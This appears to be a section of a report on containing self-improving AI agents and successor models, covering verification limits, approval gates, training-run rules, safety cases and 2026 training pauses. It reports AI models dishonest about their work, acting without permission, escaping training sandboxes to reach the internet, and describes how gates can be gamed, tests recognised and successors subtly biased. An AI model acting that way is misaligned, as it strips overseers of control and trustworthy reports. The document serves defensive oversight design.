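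Shared budgets, delegation rules, message controls and group shutdown are easiest to enforce when one organisation runs every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this situation from one in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and from one in which agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If a company's agent hires an outside agent, the company can limit how much it pays and what data it shares, but it can't count or shut down the helpers that the outside agent starts.

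## Whether any check can approve the next version of a self-improving system

When an agent in a sandbox writes a new version of itself, the sandbox can run that version under the old limits without anyone knowing what it will do. Certifying that the new version is safe to run with more freedom, such as a larger budget or access to a live service, requires predicting its behavior. Several mathematical results limit how well an automatic check can make that prediction, and people sometimes cite them as proof that containment itself is impossible.

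### Rice's theorem and the incomputability argument

Suppose a company has a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will ever delete the user's files. Someone gives it this program:

1. Check the even numbers 4, 6, 8, … in turn, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes.
2. Delete the user's files.

The program deletes the files only if such a number exists, so the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. If step 1 ran any other computation instead, we could tell from the checker's answer whether that computation ever stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

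Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines, which a check can easily determine.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reduction to harm. They model a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. A program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people defeats every such strategy. They extend this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, on inputs as complex as the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve containment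 in every case, although approximate methods might make the error rate very small.

Their definition requires a verdict on the whole program before it runs, whereas a reference monitor checks each action as the program attempts it. If the Goldbach program runs in a sandbox that blocks deletions, the files survive whether or not step 1 ever stops. The monitor only has to recognise an attempted deletion, which is easy. Recognising "harm to humans" is much harder, but that is because the rule is hard to write, not because of Turing's proof. The theorem rules out a perfect test of which programs can safely run unconfined, but it doesn't rule out confinement.

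*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge University research centre, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a program simple enough to verify could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that even an AI that surpasses people at all their usual tasks would not need to run arbitrary subroutines, and that its designers could make it easier to check.

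CSER is right about the logic, but today's coding agents are closer to what the other side assumes, because an agent with a shell runs whatever program the model writes. The reply works better for the small, fixed part of a harness, which developers can keep simple enough to verify.

### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

A check can avoid Rice's theorem by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, works this way. Whoever will run a program publishes a safety rule, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that it obeys the rule. The supplier has to find the proof, which may be very hard. A small checker then goes through the proof line by line and rejects the program if any line fails. The checker always finishes because the proof has finitely many lines.

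The drawback is that the check also rejects safe programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate sound if it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects an improvement. They prove that an automatic gate that always reaches a decision cannot be both, so a sound one must reject some improvements. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

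| The gate's verdict | What the candidate then does | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Fails the task | It accepted a change that was no improvement |
| Reject | Succeeds at the task | It rejected an improvement |

The same proof works if the score measures safety instead of success. It also applies to a gate that makes random choices, even one allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code would prevent an agent from deliberately building this candidate, but an agent that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate.

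A gate that demands proofs is sound, so it must be incomplete, and Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every change the gate accepts by trying all possible proofs. No computer can list every real improvement, because some of them replace a version that would have run forever without succeeding, and running that version for any length of time cannot confirm this. The gate must therefore miss some real improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the list of accepted changes, and a computer could then list every real improvement, which is impossible.

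This does not establish what share of useful changes a proof requirement would block, which depends on how the agent writes its code. If the agent rewrites a file-search tool in a restricted language that has no way to name files outside the workspace, the proof is short. If the new tool calls a shell, there may be no usable proof, in which case the gate will reject the tool even if it is harmless.

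A developer could instead train a classifier to recognise safe changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines whether such a classifier can keep accepting improvements forever while the total risk stays bounded. In one calculation, the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. If it may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A verifier that can prove that half of the safe changes are safe accepts 500,000 in a million.

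The comparison depends heavily on how much the classifier's curves overlap. By the same formula, a classifier with curves three standard deviations apart could accept about 40,000 safe changes in a million. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), all 18 classifier configurations failed, with separations of up to two standard deviations. The verifier's figure is also optimistic. Scrivens tested a verifier on updates to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted 35% of the safe updates and none of the unsafe ones, but its guarantee relied on estimated constants. The verifier also accepts only changes small enough that the model's behaviour cannot cross a safety margin, which excludes a complete redesign.

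### Tests with a time limit

Most real gates run tests and stop them after a fixed time. Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate can be both sound and complete for the score it measures if it considers a limited number of candidates, because it can run them all. The candidate that does the opposite of the gate's verdict no longer defeats the gate, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

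However, the measured score can rise while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions in which every update speeds up one task and breaks another. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
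| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update even though nothing in the example is trying to fool it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal correct but slow answers that later versions no longer produce. They leave open how quickly performance could fall if the system learned when these longer evaluations happen. A two-hour safety test has a similar weakness if the agent will then run for a month.

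### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the extreme case of requiring proof, because it must prove that a change to any part of its code is an improvement before making it. An improvement is a change that raises expected utility, a measure of how well the machine is expected to achieve its goals. If a rewrite changes how the machine reasons, the current version needs a justification for relying on the next version's conclusions. This is difficult for logical reasons, even when both versions reason in exactly the same way.

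The obstacle is Löb's theorem. Let *S* be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let *A* be any statement. *S* can prove "if *S* proves *A*, then *A* is true" only if it can prove *A* itself. If *S* could prove that sentence for every *A*, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Since *S* is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

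*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), drawing on a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes a machine that may take a certain action once it has verified a statement *A*. The machine builds an assistant that reasons within the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. The machine now knows that *A* is provable, but it cannot conclude that *A* is true. It has to recheck the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

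A designer can fix this case by allowing the machine to act on "*A* is provable" as well as on *A*. But the machine might instead prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable", which should be enough but still doesn't allow it to act. Weaver handles such cases by also letting the machine act on assertible statements, meaning those that have a perfect justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it avoids the contradiction because it does not prove that assertible statements are true.

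It is much harder for the machine to approve a successor that will act independently, because it must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. A system can often vouch for a weaker one, but each successor in a long line would then be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line in which each agent can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. Weaver gives another, in which each agent must meet a standard one step stricter than its predecessor's. The steps count down from a number with no definite value, so the countdown never reaches zero. He admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

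Later work changes how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. All of these results concern idealised reasoners, and a language model doesn't reason from a fixed list of axioms.

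Löb's theorem also matters less if the proof checker stays fixed and outside the system. People trust Dafny because of its design and track record, and it does not have to prove its own reliability. The difficulty returns when a proposed rewrite would replace the checker. Weaver mentions a simpler alternative, which is to restrict the parts of its code that a self-modifying machine may rewrite.

### Capacity and the two-gate test

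A gate that accepts whichever version scores better also depends on the score carrying over to new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when this still holds for a self-modifying system.

Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure as the largest number of examples that a set of models can fit no matter what the correct answers are. For example, suppose each model uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. Polynomials of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points. If a system has 100 examples and reaches degree 99, it can therefore get a perfect score on them even if the labels are random, so the score is no evidence that it will classify the next example correctly.

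Now suppose the system raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score. Each change looks reasonable, but without a cap the system may end up able to fit any data. Wang and colleagues prove that a system keeps its guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the whole set of models it could reach has bounded capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a system that can switch between infinitely many versions may have unlimited capacity even when each version contains a single fixed model and so has a capacity of zero.

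They propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates:

- On examples kept aside for testing, the measured error must fall by at least 2*ε* + *τ*. Here *ε* is a bound on how far a measured error is likely to be from the true one, and *τ* is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.
- The new version must stay within a set of models whose capacity is capped, and the designer must fix that set before looking at the test examples.

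If *ε* is two percentage points and *τ* is one, the measured error has to fall by at least five points. Even if the old version's true error is two points lower than measured and the new version's is two points higher, the real improvement is still at least one point. A system that starts with a 20% error rate, and whose best reachable model has 12%, can therefore have at most eight changes accepted.

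The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large models often perform well without the theorem's guarantee. To use the second gate on a coding agent, a developer would need to calculate the combined capacity of its model, tools and memory, and how to do this is an open problem. Both gates measure error rather than harm, so a new version could pass them by getting better at a dangerous task.

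The system also must not be able to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues say that the gates must be fixed, enforced from outside, or changeable only in ways that preserve the cap. They do not claim to solve the problem of how to protect these safeguards in turn.

### Frozen weights and an expanding harness

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that frozen weights do not show that an agent's reach is fixed. Their argument applies to a company that hopes to avoid approving each new version by freezing the model's weights and letting the agent change only its harness.

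If quality starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 0.9, repeated revision can add at most 0.5 in total, so at most 50 rounds can each gain 0.01 or more. Improvement must level off while that ceiling stays fixed. It can continue at a steady rate only if the set of changes the agent can make keeps growing.

They hypothesize that an agent can enlarge this set by rewriting its harness. For example, it might write a script that isolates tests, keep the script for later rounds, and use it to check repairs that it couldn't check before. They also assume that the frozen weights ultimately limit how much the agent can improve, however good the harness becomes. Under these two assumptions, improvement must eventually stop, but it need not slow steadily before then. Companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a harness that an agent rewrites between assessments could go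 unexamined.

The evidence does not test this hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs. The stronger model's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But bugs it had already fixed could add no further gains, and the remaining ones were harder. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, each saved change also tended to alter less code than the one before. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, so it may just be how people and machines edit code.

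They propose, but did not run, an experiment that would keep one model fixed and gradually improve its harness, first letting it run tests, then search code, and finally write tools and keep them. If the hypothesis is right, the model should solve tasks with the better harnesses that it cannot solve with the simpler ones in any number of attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with frozen weights are suggestive, but they could reflect greater reliability at tasks the first agent could sometimes do, rather than new abilities.

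The assumed ceiling may also have little practical use, because an agent that can rent computers and train another model could do far more than its own weights allow.

### A boundary that never approves a successor

With a fixed boundary outside the code that the agent can edit, no one needs to determine whether the new version is better, whether its proofs are reliable or how much it can learn. Moon and Varshney's theorem holds even for a candidate designed to defeat an approval gate, but the boundary still depends on the theorem's assumptions.

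The developer will probably still want a gate to choose which versions to keep, but a mistake by that gate does less harm if it doesn't also grant permissions. If it accepts a bad version, the agent wastes part of its budget or does poor work within the old limits. The same mistake by a gate that grants permissions would let the new version do things the old limits would have prevented.

If Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are right, the agent inside a boundary may become much stronger even though nobody has retrained the model. Developers should therefore test the boundary again after large changes to the harness, not only when they install a new model. A test of the first version is weak evidence about whether later versions could find a gap.

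The successor also never gains permissions under this arrangement, so a coding agent that has become much better at repairing software still can't deploy the repairs. If the company wants to allow that, it must again decide whether to trust that version with that permission. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, but this gives no reason to expect the person to be right.

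The company can make the decision easier by granting permissions whose worst possible damage it can calculate. If it permanently limits total payments to $2,000, it only has to decide whether it can afford to lose that much, without predicting what the new version will do. The damage from deploying code to a live website has no such limit unless the company can restrict how many customers each deployment reaches and reverse it quickly.

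## Successor models, and containment code written by AI

An agent can take part in self-improvement without editing its own harness, by helping its developer build the next model. It can write training code, generate data and grade answers. Some months later the developer has a model with new weights, which may replace the one inside the agent. All this work passes through the developer's engineering systems, where the most consequential actions are merging code, changing an evaluator, starting a training run and releasing a model.

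### Four actions that a check can cover

Each of these actions happens in a system people built, such as a code repository or the scheduler that assigns jobs to computers. A developer can therefore add the action to the action interface and write a rule for it.

Suppose an agent may propose training runs for a project with 10,000 processor-hours to spend. Let *used*(*s*) be the hours that earlier runs have reserved, *cost*(*r*) the hours that run *r* asks for, and *hash*(*r*) a short fingerprint computed from the run's code, data and settings. The framework starts the run only if

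a person has signed *hash*(*r*), and *used*(*s*) + *cost*(*r*) ≤ 10,000

The first condition ties the signature to one exact run. If the agent gets a signature and then swaps in a different dataset, the fingerprint changes and the framework blocks the run. The second condition is a running total, like the one for payments. The scheduler also has to stop each run when it has used the hours it reserved, or the agent could reserve 100 hours and use 5,000.

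The fingerprint covers only what exists when the run starts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. Much of what the model learns from therefore doesn't exist yet when a person signs.

The other three actions allow similar rules.

| Action | What a rule can require | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Merge code | A reviewer's signature on this exact change, and more signatures for files that belong to the check | Whether the reviewer missed a flaw |
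| Change an evaluator | The old evaluator stays in force until a person approves the new one | Whether the new evaluator measures the right thing |
| Start a training run | Signed code, data and settings, and a cap on computing time | What the trained model will tend to do |
| Release a model | Signatures and test results for exactly these weights, and an approved destination | How the model will behave in use |

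A company could also require extra approval for any change that replaces an evaluator with a weaker kind. Such a rule could use the ranking by Chen and colleagues, which runs from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, the weakest. They observe that self-improvement has succeeded most where the evaluator was strong. Somebody still has to decide what is worth evaluating, which the ranking doesn't help with.

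### Why a model's dispositions do not fit in a rule

A model's dispositions are the ways it tends to act, including in situations that nobody has tested. A model's release event contains a file of weights, a destination and perhaps some test scores. An honest model and one that lies when it expects to get away with it could have the same file size and test scores. A rule can require a score of 95 on an honesty test, but a model could meet that requirement and still lie in other situations.

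Such scores can still be good enough to act on. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A rule blocking any release with a lower alignment score than the last one would also have stopped this model, but it would not stop a model that recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

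Until its release, a new model can run inside the old boundary without anyone knowing its dispositions, because the theorem holds for any model.

But the old model can influence what its successor is like, and checking each event at the boundary wouldn't reveal it. For example, a company might use its current model to grade answers while training the next one, and the current model might give slightly higher marks to answers that hide a mistake. Each mark is permitted and within the normal range, but after a million of them, the next model may have learned to hide mistakes.

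A check can at least make a model's influence on its successors traceable, by refusing any training example or grade that lacks a record of which model produced it. OpenAI has proposed something similar, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company wants training systems to make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that developers can remove the effects. The records help only after someone discovers that the model was misaligned, and by then developers may have to discard a successor that took months to train.

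### How much of the work AI already does

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to the company's essay on self-improvement. In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That month, the company also had about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

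The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

AI can do a large share of the work on a project and still speed it up only modestly. If AI cut the time for a quarter of a project to zero and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast. The remaining work, such as waiting for experiments or choosing what to study, would limit the speed-up.

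All these figures are Anthropic's own. METR gave an outside estimate on November 5, after spending about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very uncertain about that share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

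Employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

METR's estimate is more credible than a company's description of itself, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details could help other developers speed up too. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate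 the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

People still direct the research. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's position that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

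thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's figures reaches fully autonomous self-improvement in less than a year. That is a lot to rest on one company's recent record. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion.

Companies also set thresholds meant to warn them before the risk becomes serious, but these depend on the same uncertain measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that tightens controls at a threshold may therefore take effect months late, even if the software enforces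 it perfectly.

### When AI writes the check

An agent that writes most of a company's code may also write some of the code that contains it. This has already happened on a small scale in Moon and Varshney's experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the PocketFlow code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired proofs that failed.

Nobody has to trust Claude's proofs, because the Dafny verifier checks them. It rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, whether the model that wrote it was careless or hostile. This is a large benefit, because writing proofs takes a great deal of expert labour, and a company can give that work to an AI without relying on its honesty.

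People still have to trust the policy, the mapping between real and modelled events, and the compiler. If an AI wrote the code, Dafny will catch a step that breaks the specification, but it may miss an effect that bypasses the modelled events or a policy that doesn't express what its author wanted.

Claude also drafted part of the trusted base, which the proof does not verify, including the abstract policy and the relations that map the framework's states and events to those of the specification. If the event mapping translated every file read into a stutter (the event for "nothing happened") and the state mapping left out the record of files read, a proof could succeed for a framework that let the agent read any file.

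The information barrier and the three tests reduce this risk. In addition, the step that repairs failed proofs is allowed to edit only the proof file, so it can't weaken the main theorem to make it easier to prove. But it can change the mapping as well as the invariant, because both are in that file. A language model also invents the planted mistake for the third test. As silent abstention showed, a specification can pass all three tests without protecting anything.

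### Thompson's compiler

The compiler is harder to check by reading. A compiler translates the source code that people read into the code that a machine runs, and most compilers are themselves compiled programs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a trap to explain why this makes checking harder in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password.
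2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

The source code is now clean, but compiling it with the installed compiler produces another compiler with the trap. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a program they have reason to distrust.

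Dafny's proofs are also about source code, so a compiler with such a trap could translate a verified file check into Python that lets one particular path through. Moon and Varshney's tests of the translated program would probably reveal a missing check, but not one that failed only for a path nobody tried. Thompson's argument shows that this is possible, but it isn't evidence that any AI has done it. The possibility matters more as AI writes more of the tools that build other tools, because a trap or an accidental error could pass from one version to the next.

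The programmer David A. Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's trap that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If compilation is repeatable and the suspect compiler has no trap, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The test works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trap. A company would have much less reason to assume this if its AI wrote both compilers than if the second were an old compiler written by strangers.

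### Safety cases before training

The value of a sign-off on a training run depends on the signer's reasons. Other industries ask for those reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing AI systems, including training them.

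OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal covers containment, alignment training and monitoring.

To test containment, OpenAI recommends having versions of the model saved during training attack the sandboxes, and testing every service the model could access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the example of an internet cache, which is similar to the kind of service that carried the agents' messages in July. Developers would also store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them.

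*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, a journalist at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the approval process. After the team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

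Some of this could become a containment check. A scheduler can block a run until it has all the required signatures. It can also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, which OpenAI also recommends. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, when staff noticed the suspicious activity but let the evaluation continue.

A complete safety case would not establish that a run is safe, because a well-organised argument can still be wrong. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. thezvi thinks the list would be a great improvement on current practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.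 Hossain and Mahmud's results support counting attempts, since their rule blocked every forbidden change without making the model much less likely to try one.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training when it published the proposal. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the company's critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems. It also expanded monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the monitored activity.

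OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. In September, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

By October 23 it was resuming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new offline environment that the company's strongest models had attacked. The attacks covered escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set a policy of training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, but it concludes from the July incident that sandboxes alone are not enough.

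Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It described the decision as independent of any safety incident.

These pauses are examples of a boundary that an organisation sets for itself. They are good evidence that a company can stop valuable work for weeks when its leaders decide to. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, so they give little reason to expect that a company will stop in time. A pause also does not show that training is safe afterwards, since the chatbot incident came less than a month after the large run restarted.

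A pause also binds only the company that chooses it. OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Around December 1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce the limits.

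They would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity presumably wouldn't reflect gains from a better harness either, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because the weights stay the same. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

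### Independent control and human ownership of the policy

For successor models, the most important additional boundary is independent control of training, evaluation and release. The agent that proposes a training run should not be able to approve it, edit the tests used to evaluate the result or publish the weights. Each of these actions needs its own credentials, stored where the agent can't access them.

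Reviewers with separate credentials can still make the same mistakes if they share the same judgement. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model, all three may miss it 10% of the time, in which case the second and third reviews add nothing. A company that uses Claude to write training code, review it and grade the successor should therefore have people or quite different systems do some of the checking.

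People inside one company may also share a reason to approve a run. The leaders who could veto one under OpenAI's proposal all work for OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees some of these decisions, and OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* describes it as independent and chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. Anthropic has committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company. An evaluator who can only publish an opinion has less control than one whose signature the scheduler requires to start a run, and companies have been more willing to offer access than a veto.

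The other boundary is that people must own the policy. An AI can write the proof, most of the code and even a draft of the rules, but people have to decide which events count as harm and approve every change to that decision. This works only if they can understand what they are approving. The three rules for PocketFlow fit in a paragraph. If an AI wrote a 5,000-line policy, a person's approval of it would be a formality, much like the approvals that Claude Code's users gave with less and less attention.

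People can make the review easier by writing test cases before the AI drafts anything. For the retrieval agent, one case might be "try to open a document that is not on the approved list". If the specification allowed the attempt, or had no event for it, the reviewer would know something was wrong without reading the proof. Choosing good cases takes time, and if METR is right about the pace at Anthropic, reviewers there now have about half as long for each step in capability as they had a year earlier.
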